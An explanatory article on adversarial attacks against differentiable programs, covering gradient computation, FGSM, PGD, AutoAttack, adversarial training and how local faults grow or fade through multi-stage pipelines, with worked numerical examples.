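# Adversarial attacks on differentiable programs and the spread of local faults through pipelines

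## What a differentiable program is and where an attacker can reach it

A differentiable program is software for which a computer can calculate how the output would change if any input or internal value changed slightly. Neural networks are the best-known kind, but image renderers, physics simulators and numerical solvers can also be differentiable. Engineers build programs this way so that they can tune them by gradient methods, which repeatedly compute the derivative of an error measure with respect to every adjustable number and move each number a little in the direction that lowers the error. An attacker looks for a small change, to an input or to something inside the program, that makes the output badly wrong or stops the program from producing one, and often uses the same kind of calculation to find it.

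Large differentiable programs usually consist of several components, or stages. When the output of one component is the input of another, they form a pipeline. In a driving system, for example, a network that detects objects in camera images may feed another that predicts where the objects will move, and a planner then chooses a path. A local fault is a wrong value inside or at the output of one component, whether an attacker or an accident caused it. Later components compute with whatever they receive, so a fault in the detector can affect the steering, and the error can grow or shrink along the way.

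*The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (Blondel and Roulet, 2024) defines differentiable programming as a style of programming in which software can automatically differentiate complex programs from end to end, including programs with branches, loops and data structures. The technique is decades old, but it has a recent name, which Andrej Karpathy and Yann LeCun helped to popularise in 2017 and 2018.

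### The forward pass and the backward pass

PyTorch and JAX, two widely used Python frameworks, compute derivatives automatically, so a programmer writes only the ordinary calculation. This is called automatic differentiation. Even a very long calculation breaks down into additions, multiplications and other elementary operations whose derivatives are known and can be combined using the chain rule of calculus. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) describes a common method in which the framework records each operation on a "tape" as it happens, then works through the tape in reverse to compute the derivatives.

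The forward pass runs the stages in order, produces the output and stores the intermediate values. The backward pass starts from the output and propagates derivatives through the stages in reverse order.

For a component with several inputs and outputs, the derivative is a matrix, the Jacobian. If the component f has P inputs and M outputs, its Jacobian J has M rows and P columns, and the entry in row i and column j is the derivative of output i with respect to input j. For a small change δ in the input,

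f(x + δ) ≈ f(x) + Jδ,

with an error that shrinks faster than δ does. Now take a program of three stages, s₁ = f₁(x), s₂ = f₂(s₁) and y = f₃(s₂). By the chain rule, its Jacobian is the product of the stages' Jacobians, with the last stage on the left:

J = J₃ J₂ J₁.

Each factor depends on the values that reached that stage in this particular run.

A small example shows what the backward pass computes along the way. Suppose the first of three stages turns two numbers (x₁, x₂) into their sum and difference, (x₁ + x₂, x₁ − x₂). The middle stage squares the sum and leaves the difference alone. The last stage adds the square to four times the difference. For the input (1, 2), the forward pass gives (3, −1), then (9, −1), then 5. The backward pass starts with the last stage's Jacobian, the row (1, 4). Multiplying by the middle stage's Jacobian gives (6, 4), and multiplying that by the first stage's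 gives (10, 2). So a small rise in x₁ moves the output about ten times as far, and a small rise in x₂ about twice as far. The intermediate row (6, 4) is equally useful to an attacker, because it gives the effect of a small fault inserted between the first and middle stages.

Without automatic differentiation, one can estimate a gradient (the derivatives of a single output, listed as a vector) by changing each input slightly and rerunning the program, which takes P + 1 runs for P inputs. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels holds 150,528 values, so one gradient would take 150,529 runs. By Blondel and Roulet's count, the backward pass obtains it with roughly twice the computation of a single run. It uses more memory, however, because it needs the intermediate values from the forward pass.

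*DaCe AD* (Boudaoud, Calotoiu and colleagues, 2025) describes an engine that stores the outcome of each condition during the forward pass and, on the backward pass, skips the branches that did not run. The derivative therefore describes only the path that the program took. If a change is big enough to flip a condition, its effect may be very different from what the derivative predicts.

### Measuring the size of a change

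A norm measures the size of a vector, and an attack counts as small only relative to such a measure. The 2-norm is ordinary length, ‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²). The maximum norm, ‖δ‖∞ = max |δᵢ|, is the largest change to any single value. The perturbation budget ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make in a stated norm, so ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

The norm matters as much as the size of the budget. In the example above, an attacker with a budget of 0.1 in the maximum norm can raise both inputs by 0.1. The gradient gives a predicted rise in the output of 0.1 × (10 + 2) = 1.2, and the true rise is 1.24. The same change has a 2-norm of about 0.14, which exceeds a budget of 0.1 in that norm. The gap widens with more inputs. If all 150,528 values of the image change by ε, the 2-norm of the change is about 388ε.

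A Jacobian describes a component near one input. The Lipschitz constant covers all of them. A function g is β-Lipschitz if, for every pair of inputs w and v,

‖g(w) − g(v)‖₂ ≤ β ‖w − v‖₂,

and the smallest β for which this holds is the Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which the component can magnify a difference between two inputs. The sum-and-difference stage has a constant of √2, about 1.41, since it stretches every difference by exactly that factor. The squaring stage has no finite constant over all numbers, because squares grow ever faster. If the number to be squared always lies between 0 and 3, the constant is 6. Blondel and Roulet accordingly also define the property over a restricted set of inputs and for other norms. Multiplying the stages' constants gives a ceiling on error growth through the whole program, though often a very loose one.

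### Components other than neural networks

A renderer turns a description of shapes, materials and lights into an image. A differentiable renderer can also calculate how each pixel would change if, say, a lamp moved. *Same Physics, Different Gradients* (Shu, Huang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of differentiable physics, names Mitsuba 2 as an example. Calculating these changes is difficult at the edges of objects, where a tiny movement can hide one surface behind another and make a pixel's colour jump.

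Physics simulators advance the state of a scene, typically positions and velocities, one time step at a time. Each step is a stage with its own Jacobian, so the Jacobian of a thousand-step simulation is a product of a thousand Jacobians. *Embedding Physics Priors in Robot Learning* (2026) lists Brax, a rigid-body simulator that runs on JAX, among current engines. The trouble in simulators comes at contact, when objects touch and their motion changes abruptly.

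Solver layers solve an optimisation problem or a set of equations inside a larger program, usually by improving a guess until it is good enough. Some simulators of cloth and elastic bodies use a solver such as Newton's method at every time step to find positions that satisfy the equations of motion. Shu and colleagues point out that two engines can model the same physics and still return different derivatives for such a step. One may differentiate every iteration that the solver ran, while another may apply the implicit function theorem, which derives the sensitivity of a solution from the equations it satisfies, regardless of how the solver found it. The two derivatives approach each other only when both the solution and its sensitivities converge, and simulators often stop after a few iterations. An attacker who uses an engine's gradient therefore may not have the derivative of the program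 that runs.

Image processing has also become differentiable. Halide, a programming language for fast image-processing code, has had an extension that generates gradients since 2018. Gradients are also becoming available for ordinary scientific code. Boudaoud and colleagues tested their engine on NPBench, a suite of numerical programs ranging from weather calculations to deep learning models. Without changing the programs' code, they obtained gradients for 38 of the 46 that were compatible with automatic differentiation. This is convenient for scientists, but it also widens the range of software that anyone with the source code can probe with gradients.

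### Four points of entry

The most familiar way to attack a differentiable program is through its input. The attacker alters an image, a sound or a sensor reading, and the program processes it as usual. The attacker needs no access to the machine that runs the program. Most research on adversarial examples (inputs altered so that a model gets them wrong) is about this kind of attack.

An attacker may instead alter the values passed between components, called activations in neural networks. This becomes realistic when the components run on different computers or belong to different companies. If someone changes the sum in the three-stage example from 3 to 5 on its way to the squaring stage, the output becomes 21 instead of 5. The backward pass also gives the wrong gradient at the input, (14, 6) instead of (10, 2), because the slope of a square depends on the number squared.

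During training, derivatives travel in the opposite direction, and an attacker can target them too. An activation gradient is the derivative of the loss (the error measure that training tries to reduce) with respect to an activation, and each stage needs it to update its own parameters. Tampering with one doesn't change the current output, but it corrupts the parameter updates of the earlier stages. In the equations that Shu and colleagues give for simulators, the backward pass computes the derivative at each time step from the one after it, so an error introduced at step 500 enters the calculation for steps 499, 498 and so on down to the start.

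The last point of entry is the program's stored parameters and code, including the libraries it calls. A fault here persists from run to run until somebody finds it.

Standard security categories cover these four only partly. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists six capabilities that an attacker of predictive AI might have. Control of test data corresponds to access to the program's input, and control of training data gives the same access during training. Control of the model and control of the source code correspond to access to stored parameters and code, and source code here includes random number generators and third-party libraries. The remaining two are the ability to send queries and a restriction on changing the labels of training data. None of the six covers tampering with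 activations between components. The closest match for altered gradients is the malicious update that a participant can send in federated learning, where many parties train one model together.

### What the attacker knows and wants

An attacker's ability to change something is separate from their knowledge of how the system works. With white-box access, the attacker knows everything about the program and can compute exact gradients. Vassilev and colleagues' definition includes knowledge of the training data, and it also covers adaptive attacks, which an attacker designs with knowledge of the defence. Few real attackers know this much, but researchers assume it to find out how a system performs in the worst case.

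With black-box access, the attacker sees only inputs and outputs. With gray-box access, the attacker also knows part of the system, such as a model's architecture but not its parameters. *Beyond Vulnerabilities* (2025) describes how such an attacker can train a surrogate, a stand-in model built from the known parts, and use it to craft attacks. Pipelines are well suited to gray-box attacks because a company may combine a public image model, which anyone can download and differentiate, with a private planner.

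Attackers also differ in what they want to achieve. A wrong output, which Vassilev and colleagues call an integrity violation, might be a stop sign that the program reads as a speed limit sign. An unavailable output, or availability breakdown, is one that arrives too late or never. In a pipeline the two spread differently. Later stages may accept a wrong value as if it were sound, whereas a missing value can stall every stage that waits for it. (The taxonomy's third aim, extracting private information about the training data or the model, is a separate subject.)

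Gradients help with either aim, but they are not always the cause of the weakness. In the worked example, raising both inputs by 0.1 moves the output by 1.24. Deleting the code that computes gradients would slow the attacker's search but leave that sensitivity unchanged. For one well-behaved class of functions, Blondel and Roulet report that the best methods using only function values need about P times as many steps as the best gradient methods, where P is the number of inputs. They consider such methods practical mainly for problems with few inputs. Those figures are for finding an optimum, but an attacker needs only one input that is bad enough. An attacker with only black-box access can also carry out energy-latency attacks, which increase a model's running time or power use.

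A defence that only spoils the gradients an attacker follows may look stronger than it is, a problem known as gradient masking. Shu and colleagues note that even an exact gradient can fail to help an optimiser that takes steps of finite size. An attacker searching with gradients has the same difficulty.

Making a program differentiable can change how exposed it is to attack. Engineers often replace a hard threshold with a smooth curve so that derivatives exist. Well away from the threshold, a small change in the input has no effect on the hard version's output but some effect on the smooth version's. Close to the threshold, the hard version is more sensitive because a small change can flip its answer. Training by gradients also requires a backward pass, which gives an attacker a channel for tampering that a program with fixed parameters does not have.

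## Computing an attack through the whole program

An attack on a program's input is an optimisation problem. The attacker chooses a loss that is large when the output is bad, then searches for the change δ that raises it most within the budget:

maximise L(f(x + δ), t) over all δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Here f is the whole program, x is the original input and t is the correct output. The program's parameters stay fixed.

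Carlini, Athalye and colleagues explain in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) that this problem is usually too hard to solve exactly, so practical attacks only approximate the worst case. A successful attack proves that a damaging input exists, but an attack may fail only because it is weak. Random testing is even weaker. If a program fails on one input in a billion, a million random tests have less than a 0.1% chance of finding a failure.

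### The fast gradient sign method

Early attacks on neural networks used L-BFGS, a general-purpose optimiser that was slow for this job. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced it with a single step. They used the linear approximation of the loss, in which a change δ adds g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ, where g is the gradient with respect to the input. To make this sum as large as possible under a maximum-norm budget, the attacker moves every value by the full ε, up where its derivative is positive and down where it is negative:

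δ = ε · sign(g).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). It takes one forward pass, one backward pass and an addition. Its effect on a linear function grows with the number of inputs. If the function has n weights of average size m, the step changes the output by εmn, although no single input moves by more than ε. Random noise of the same size changes the output little because its contributions mostly cancel. On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, Goodfellow and colleagues used an ε of 0.25 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. People can still read such images, but an undefended network got 89.4% of them wrong.

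The method works the same way on a program with several stages. Take one with two inputs and these three stages:

u = 3x₁ − 2x₂, v = u², y = 1/(2 − v).

Suppose the attacker wants to make y as large as possible and so uses y as the loss. For the input (0.5, 0.2), the forward pass gives u = 1.1, v = 1.21 and y = 1.266. The backward pass starts at the last stage, where the derivative of y with respect to v is 1/(2 − v)², or about 1.60. The squaring stage multiplies this by 2u = 2.2, which gives about 3.53. Multiplying by the first stage's Jacobian, (3, −2), gives the gradient at the input, about (10.6, −7.1).

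Following the signs of the gradient, the attacker raises x₁ and lowers x₂. With a budget of 0.05, the new input is (0.55, 0.15), and y rises to 5.63. The linear estimate was only 1.266 + 0.05 × (10.6 + 7.1) = 2.15, because it ignores that the last stage steepens as v approaches 2. Adding 0.05 to both inputs uses the same budget but raises y only to 1.48, since the two changes partly cancel in the first stage.

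Doubling the budget to 0.1 makes the single sign step worse. The step gives (0.6, 0.1), where v is 2.56 and y is −1.79. It jumps over v = 2, where the division fails. Attackers of solver layers deliberately seek this kind of failure.

### Projected gradient descent

*Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) describes FGSM as built for speed, not to find the best attack, and reports that several smaller steps gave better results than one large one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made the repeated version the standard test under the name projected gradient descent (PGD). It works as follows:

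1. Start at the original input or at a random point within the budget.
2. Run the program forward and backward to get the gradient at the current point.
3. Move every input value by a small step α in the direction of its derivative's sign.
4. Project the result back into the allowed region. For the maximum norm, this means clipping each value so that it stays within ε of the original.
5. Return to step 2 until the iterations run out.

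As a formula, with Π for the projection,

xᵏ⁺¹ = Π(xᵏ + α · sign(∇ₓL(xᵏ))).

For images, the projection also keeps each pixel within its legal range. (The name says "descent" because the attacker's ascent on L is a descent on −L.)

Applied to the three-stage program from the original input, with a budget of 0.1 and steps of 0.02, PGD visits these points:

| Step | Input | u | v | y |
|---|---|---|---|---|
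| 0 | (0.50, 0.20) | 1.1 | 1.21 | 1.27 |
| 1 | (0.52, 0.18) | 1.2 | 1.44 | 1.79 |
| 2 | (0.54, 0.16) | 1.3 | 1.69 | 3.23 |
| 3 | (0.56, 0.14) | 1.4 | 1.96 | 25.00 |
| 4 | (0.58, 0.12) | 1.5 | 2.25 | −4.00 |
| 5 | (0.60, 0.10) | 1.6 | 2.56 | −1.79 |

The third step finds an output of 25, which the single large step missed. PGD then moves past it because the gradient has the same signs on both sides of the failure point, and clipping holds the search at (0.6, 0.1) from then on. An attacker who keeps only the final point gets −1.79, so it is better to record the best point along the way.

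A search by small steps can also get stuck on a minor peak. To test how much this matters, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. The runs ended at widely separated points with very similar losses. They conjectured that an attacker who uses only gradients would not find points with much higher losses. This may not hold for programs other than the image classifiers they tested. As the three-stage example shows, a division can create a narrow peak that most step sizes would miss.

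### Why the attacker differentiates the whole program

The gradient in the example is a product of derivatives from all three stages. An attacker who had only the first stage would need a substitute goal, such as making u as large as possible. Starting from (0.5, 0.2), this goal happens to work because a larger u leads to a larger y.

Raising u fails as an attack from the input (0.1, 0.7), where u is −1.1 and v and y are the same as before. A sign step of 0.05 that raises u takes it to −0.85, and y falls from 1.27 to 0.78. The gradient of the whole program at this input is (−10.6, 7.1), and its sign step leads to (0.05, 0.75), where y is 5.63. The first stage's Jacobian is (3, −2) at both inputs, so only the later stages determine which direction does harm.

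When stages have more outputs, an attack on one component can also use its allowed perturbation on errors that don't affect the final result. If a change to a camera image makes a detector misplace a distant building, and the planner ignores buildings, the car drives on as before. The gradient of the planner's loss is zero with respect to outputs the planner ignores, and larger for those where a small detection error changes the path.

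Neither FGSM nor PGD requires a neural network. Sofer, Shaked and colleagues (2025), in *Unveiling and Mitigating Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Iterative Optimizers*, list two conditions: the attacker can compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and some small changes to the input have a large effect on the output. Many conventional solvers meet both. The researchers write a solver that runs for T iterations as a composition,

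f(x) = g_T(… g₂(g₁(s₀; x); x) …; x),

where s₀ is the initial guess and each g refines the previous one. The input x enters at every iteration, so the backward pass adds up T contributions to the gradient. An attacked solver can work perfectly and still return a bad answer, because it is minimising the objective for x + δ instead of the one for x. Experiments on signal recovery, on separating a data matrix into simpler parts and on steering antenna beams confirmed that such solvers are vulnerable.

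This works only if each stage has a derivative that is useful for guiding the attack. If a stage lacks one, the attacker has to approximate it or use a method that doesn't need gradients.

### AutoAttack and the measurement of robustness

Researchers usually report robust accuracy, the share of test inputs that a model still classifies correctly under attack. A weak attack misses some damaging inputs, so the reported figure can be too high, but it is never too low if the attack is valid.

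In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) traced many inflated robustness figures to two weaknesses in how people used PGD, one of which was the fixed step size. Their replacement, Auto-PGD, starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best loss has stopped improving, it halves the step and restarts from the best point so far.

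The other weakness was the loss. Classifiers compute a score for each class and convert the scores into probabilities, and the usual loss, cross-entropy, is −log p, where p is the probability of the correct class. When p is very close to 1, the gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. Multiplying all the scores by a large constant can produce this effect without changing a single decision, so a model can look robust merely because its scores are large. Croce and Hein therefore divided the gap between the correct class's score z_y and its strongest rival by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

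DLR = −(z_y − max z_i) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎), with the maximum over all i ≠ y.

Rescaling the scores does not change this ratio. The choice of loss can greatly change the measured robustness. One defended CIFAR-10 model had a robust accuracy of 89.48% when Auto-PGD used cross-entropy and 0% when it used a version of the new loss aimed at specific wrong classes.

AutoAttack, the resulting test, combines these two versions of Auto-PGD with FAB, which looks for the smallest change that causes an error, and Square Attack, which searches at random and needs no gradients. A model passes on an image only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein applied it to 49 published models without random components and measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported for all but one. The drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 models and 30 points for eight. The robust accuracy of the CIFAR-10 model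 of Mądry and colleagues fell comparatively little, from 47.04% to 44.04%.

AutoAttack is still the usual test, but it is normally run at a single budget. In the three-stage example, an attacker can push the output to at most 5.63 at a budget of 0.05, but without limit at 0.063. Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, found that changing the budget reordered nearly every defence they ranked. They also built combinations of attacks that each look for the smallest damaging change. With 4,000 forward and backward passes per input, these matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of 13 defences under the 2-norm and on at most 10 of 13 under the maximum norm. AutoAttack's figures are therefore upper limits on robustness that later attacks may lower.

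### Adversarial training

The most widely tested defence against these attacks builds them into training. Mądry and colleagues state it as a min-max problem:

minimise over θ the average, over training pairs (x, t), of max L(f_θ(x + δ), t), with the maximum over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε,

where θ stands for the program's parameters. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem. In practice, the training procedure runs PGD on each batch of examples, then updates the parameters as if the attacked examples were ordinary data. Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, justifies this for smooth losses when the attack finds the true maximum. Networks meet neither condition exactly, but in the experiments the worst-case loss fell steadily anyway.

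In 2014, Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained a network on an equal mix of clean and FGSM-attacked digits. This cut the error rate under FGSM from 89.4% to 17.9%, while training with random noise of the same maximum size left the error rate between 86% and 90%. But Mądry and colleagues found that, when the allowed changes were large, networks trained only on FGSM examples had no resistance to PGD. These networks had adapted to the narrow set of changes that a single step produces.

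Training against PGD worked better. The CIFAR-10 model of Mądry and colleagues, with a budget of 8 on the 0–255 colour scale, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same kind of network with ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under FGSM and 45.8% under PGD with 20 steps. Small networks trained against PGD sometimes learned nothing and assigned every image to the same class.

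For a pipeline, f can be the whole composition, though researchers on driving systems have also attacked the modules separately during training. Perturbing internal values instead of the input can be ineffective. When Goodfellow and colleagues perturbed hidden layers whose activations had no upper limit, the activations grew so large that a perturbation of fixed size no longer mattered. Adversarial training also works outside neural networks. Sofer and colleagues used it to reduce the sensitivity of iterative solvers whose step sizes and other settings they learned from data.

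### What adversarial training costs and achieves

PGD makes training slow because its steps must run one after another. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) report that a training iteration with a 10-step attack takes nine times as much computation as an ordinary one. *Ignition Phase* (2025) reports that, on one graphics card, an ordinary pass through the training data took 19.25 seconds and a pass with 20-step PGD took 123.85 seconds, about 6.4 times as long.

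Several methods shorten adversarial training. *Ignition Phase* replaces the first 10 to 30 of 100 passes with ordinary training, which shortens the run by about 8% to 25%. Asante, Tetteh and colleagues (2026), in *Augmentation-Guided Adversarial Training via Local Stability-Based Sample Selection*, attack only the 20–30% of examples whose scores change most, relative to the size of the change in the image, when the program crops or otherwise alters it. They report robust accuracy comparable to or higher than that of full adversarial training. *Adversarial Training Without Input Gradients via Low-Rank Householder Expansions* (2026) describes a method that needs no gradient with respect to the input. Its forward pass takes more computation, but the method takes less overall than PGD training with three or more steps.

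There is also a price in ordinary accuracy. Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, compared 186 defended models from RobustBench, a public ranking based on AutoAttack, with undefended ones. Against undefended models of the same or a similar architecture, the defended ones lost 7.6 percentage points of clean accuracy on average on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, the loss was 17.5 points. (All three figures are for the maximum norm.)

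The best CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison gets 75.28% of images right under AutoAttack and 93.6% without an attack. Part of this result comes from *MeanSparse* (2024), which is applied after training to suppress small variations in a network's internal features. The average for all 98 CIFAR-10 models at the same budget is 53.44%. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested four of the stronger ImageNet models on 1,000 images, with a budget of 4 on the 0–255 scale. The best scored 79.7% without an attack, 63.9% under 100-step PGD and 62.3% under AutoAttack. The weakest of the four fell from 71.0% to 42.2%.

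Progress in robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has slowed. *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness* (Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues, 2023) reports that the best result rose from 44% to 71% in about six years. It has since risen only a few points in the published rankings. Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% by training on 300 million synthetic images, which took more than 10²¹ arithmetic operations. They estimate that matching human performance with the same methods would take about 10³⁰, a billion times as many.

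They also predict a ceiling near 90%, and people who looked at the attacked images scored about the same. About a tenth of the images had changed so much that the original label no longer fitted. A model could therefore get a perfect score only by agreeing with labels that people reject, so the benchmark understates how close the best models are to human performance.

Robustness within a budget doesn't carry over to every other kind of input. Reznik and colleagues used an image generator to create 1,008 pictures on which pairs of robust ImageNet models disagreed, then asked 60 people to choose between the two labels. On pictures designed to make a given model disagree with another, that model matched people's choices only 48.6–51.3% of the time, which is about chance. The majority view of other participants predicted the same choices with at least 85% accuracy. The models had been trained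 against small changes to natural photographs, and these pictures were outside that set.

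## How a local error grows or fades downstream

A local fault can also start inside a program, without any change to the program's input. The size of the final error then depends on how much the later components' outputs change when their inputs change, and on any errors those components add.

### The error recursion

*Exactness at Inference* (Rocha, Dutra and colleagues, 2026) gives an upper bound on the final error using two numbers for each stage. Here g_k is stage k as it should work, and ĝ_k is the stage that actually runs, faults included. Starting from the same input x₀, the correct pipeline computes x_k = g_k(x_{k−1}) and the faulty one computes x̂_k = ĝ_k(x̂_{k−1}). The error after stage k is e_k = ‖x̂_k − x_k‖.

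To separate new error from old, compare both results with g_k(x̂_{k−1}), the output of a correct stage that receives the faulty input. By the triangle inequality,

e_k ≤ ‖ĝ_k(x̂_{k−1}) − g_k(x̂_{k−1})‖ + ‖g_k(x̂_{k−1}) − g_k(x_{k−1})‖.

The first term is the error that stage k adds. Call its upper limit ε_k (the subscript distinguishes it from the perturbation budget ε). The second term is the earlier error after a correct stage has processed it, and it is at most L_k e_{k−1}, where L_k is the Lipschitz constant of g_k. This gives the recursion

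e_k ≤ ε_k + L_k e_{k−1}, with e₀ = 0.

Substituting each line into the next gives, for three stages,

e₃ ≤ ε₃ + L₃ε₂ + L₃L₂ε₁,

and for n stages

e_n ≤ Σ_k ε_k · (L_{k+1} L_{k+2} … L_n).

The bound multiplies each stage's error by the constants of all later stages. It omits that stage's own constant because the error appears at the stage's output. If the input also has an error e₀, the bound gains one more term, e₀ times the product of all n constants.

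*Neuro Symbolic Knowledge Reasoning for Procedural Video Question Answering* (2025) works out what happens when every stage has the same constant L and adds at most the same error. If L is below 1, the total stays under a fixed ceiling however long the pipeline is. If L equals 1, it grows at most in proportion to the number of stages, and if L is above 1, the bound grows exponentially. For an error of 0.0001 per stage and 20 stages, the bounds are:

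| L | Limit on the final error |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.0002 |
| 1 | 0.002 |
| 1.5 | 0.66 |

Rocha and colleagues use this growth to explain why models that are very accurate over a single step often do badly over long chains.

*Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026), which covers networks trained to replace several small computing steps with one large one, points out that the bound applies only if the limit on the local error holds at the state the faulty pipeline actually reaches. Engineers usually measure a component's accuracy on correct inputs. An upstream fault can give the component inputs on which it is much less accurate, and the measured ε_k does not apply to those inputs.

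Many pipelines also branch. *Neural Network Approximations of Compositional Functions With Applications to Dynamical Systems* (2020) studies such networks of nodes, in which local errors interact as they travel to the output. If a stage has two inputs with errors e_a and e_b, the recursion becomes e ≤ ε + L_a e_a + L_b e_b. One upstream fault may reach the stage through both inputs, and the bound then includes it twice. The true effect may be that large or may be zero. For example, a stage that subtracts one temperature reading from another cancels any error the two readings share.

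### Faults inside the three-stage example

The program attacked earlier computes u = 3x₁ − 2x₂, then v = u², then y = 1/(2 − v). For the input (0.5, 0.2), it gives u = 1.1, v = 1.21 and y = 1.27. Adding 0.1 to u raises y by 0.52, while adding 0.1 to v raises it by only 0.18. The fault at u has a larger effect because the squaring stage magnifies it to 0.23 before the last stage. The backward pass again underestimates both increases, giving 0.35 and 0.16.

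The recursion sets no limit on these errors because the last stage has no finite Lipschitz constant; y grows without bound as v approaches 2. An engineer can fix this by clipping v, which means replacing any value above 1.5 with 1.5. Then y cannot exceed 1/(2 − 1.5) = 2, whatever the first two stages compute. The input attack with a budget of 0.05, which raised y to 5.63 without clipping, now raises it only to 2.

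With the clip in place, every stage has a finite constant. Changing both inputs by up to 0.05 moves u by up to 5 × 0.05, so the first constant is 5 in the maximum norm. Squaring followed by clipping is steepest just before the clip takes effect, at u = √1.5, where the slope is 2.45. The last stage is steepest at v = 1.5, where the slope is 4. The product bound on the change in y is therefore

5 × 2.45 × 4 × 0.05 = 2.45,

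which is over three times the actual change of 0.73. The first factor is exact, because the attacker chose the signs that move u furthest. But only about half of the rise in u takes effect before v reaches the clip, and the last stage has a slope of 4 only at the very end of the path.

Clipping produces a wrong output when the correct v is above the limit. For example, an input whose correct v is 1.8 should give y = 5, but the clipped program returns 2. Clipping also doesn't protect against faults that occur after it. If v is 1.5 after clipping and a fault then adds 0.4, y becomes 10. When two machines exchange v, the receiving machine should therefore clip it directly before the division.

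### Worst-case and typical errors

The recursion assumes that each stage magnifies the error as much as it can and that all the contributions add up. Many errors grow less than this because they don't lie in the direction to which a stage is sensitive. In the example, raising x₁ by 0.02 and x₂ by 0.03 leaves u unchanged, because the two effects cancel. Random noise over thousands of inputs mostly cancels in the same way, so it does far less harm than an FGSM step of equal size.

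Similarly, averaging protects well against scattered faults but poorly against coordinated ones. If a stage averages 100 sensor readings, an error of 0.1 in every reading shifts the average by 0.1, so the Lipschitz constant is 1 in the maximum norm. Independent random errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 shift the average by only about 0.01, and an attacker who changes a single reading by 0.1 shifts it by 0.001.

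Rounding can remove an error, since 2.3 and 2.4 both become 2. But 2.49 and 2.51 round to different whole numbers, so an error of 0.02 becomes an error of 1. Any discrete decision behaves this way. If a detector reports a pedestrian only when a score reaches 0.5, raising the score from 0.499 to 0.501 adds a pedestrian to the planner's input. No finite Lipschitz constant bounds the jump, and the gradient is zero on both sides, so it doesn't show that a jump is near.

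A function can have a small listed constant and still make such a jump. *The Finite Primitive Basis Theorem for Computational Imaging* (2026) lists constants for common imaging operations, including phase wrapping, which reduces an angle to a range of length 2π. The constant for phase wrapping is 1, but it holds only within each branch of the function. If the range runs from −π to π, an error of 0.002 in the angle can change the output from 3.141 to −3.140, a jump of 6.28.

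According to the same work, one or two stages usually dominate the product of constants in practical imaging systems. Its main example is X-ray tomography, where an exponential describes how the body absorbs the beam and a logarithm reverses that step. The slope of a logarithm at t is 1/t, so it magnifies a small error about a thousandfold at a detector reading of 0.001 but only about twofold at 0.5. A bound that allows readings down to 10⁻⁸ has to use a constant of 10⁸, although real signals stay well above 10⁻⁸. Engineers can therefore gain most by finding the steepest stage and restricting the values that reach it.

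Designers can also build stages with small Lipschitz constants. *CorrectNet* (2022) concerns analog chips that store a network's weights as physical quantities, which deviate from their intended values. The method penalises large Lipschitz constants during training, so that a layer does not amplify the errors it receives, and adds compensation for selected layers. *FlowForge* (2026), a system that predicts fluid flow in stages, includes a proof that an upstream error fades geometrically if the later stages' constants are below 1. The proof holds all other inputs fixed, so it does not cover an error that arrives by several routes. The drawback of small constants is that they shrink real differences between inputs as well as errors.

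### Programs that repeat one step

Simulators, iterative solvers and many forecasting models apply the same step repeatedly, and each repetition multiplies a small error by another Jacobian. Over a thousand steps, an error that grows by 1% per step becomes about 21,000 times larger, while one that shrinks by 1% per step falls to about 0.004% of its original size. The backward pass multiplies the same Jacobians, so gradients explode or vanish in the same way.

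An error can shrink for a few steps and then grow. Suppose each step halves the first component of an error and multiplies the second by 1.5. The error (1, 0.1) starts with a length of about 1.00, shrinks to 0.34 after two steps and reaches 1.14 after six. Someone who tested only the first two steps might conclude that the program damps errors. If the Jacobian is the same at every step, the long-run behaviour depends on its eigenvalues (here 0.5 and 1.5), the factors by which it scales vectors whose direction it preserves.

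In a chaotic program, tiny differences between two runs grow until the runs have little in common. *Gradients are Not All You Need* (Metz, Freeman et al., 2021) examined how this affects gradients. One test case was Ant, a locomotion task in the Brax simulator, with a neural network as the controller. The loss changed smoothly with the network's parameters over a few time steps, but over more steps it became extremely jagged, and the variance of the gradients across random runs grew exponentially. The controller was part of the cause. With ordinary random parameters, many eigenvalues of the step's Jacobian exceeded 1 and the gradients exploded, whereas with parameters a hundredth of that size, many eigenvalues were close to 1 and the gradients did not explode.

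Repeating the step f(s) = 1 − |1 − 2s| shows that an exact gradient can be of little use in a chaotic program. The step maps the numbers from 0 to 1 onto the same range and has a slope of 2 or −2 almost everywhere. After 30 steps, the slope is about plus or minus a billion. At that slope, moving the input by a millionth would change the output by about 1,000, but the output never leaves the range from 0 to 1. The slope is accurate only for input changes of less than about a billionth. An attacker who makes larger changes can't use its size or its sign to predict how the output will change.

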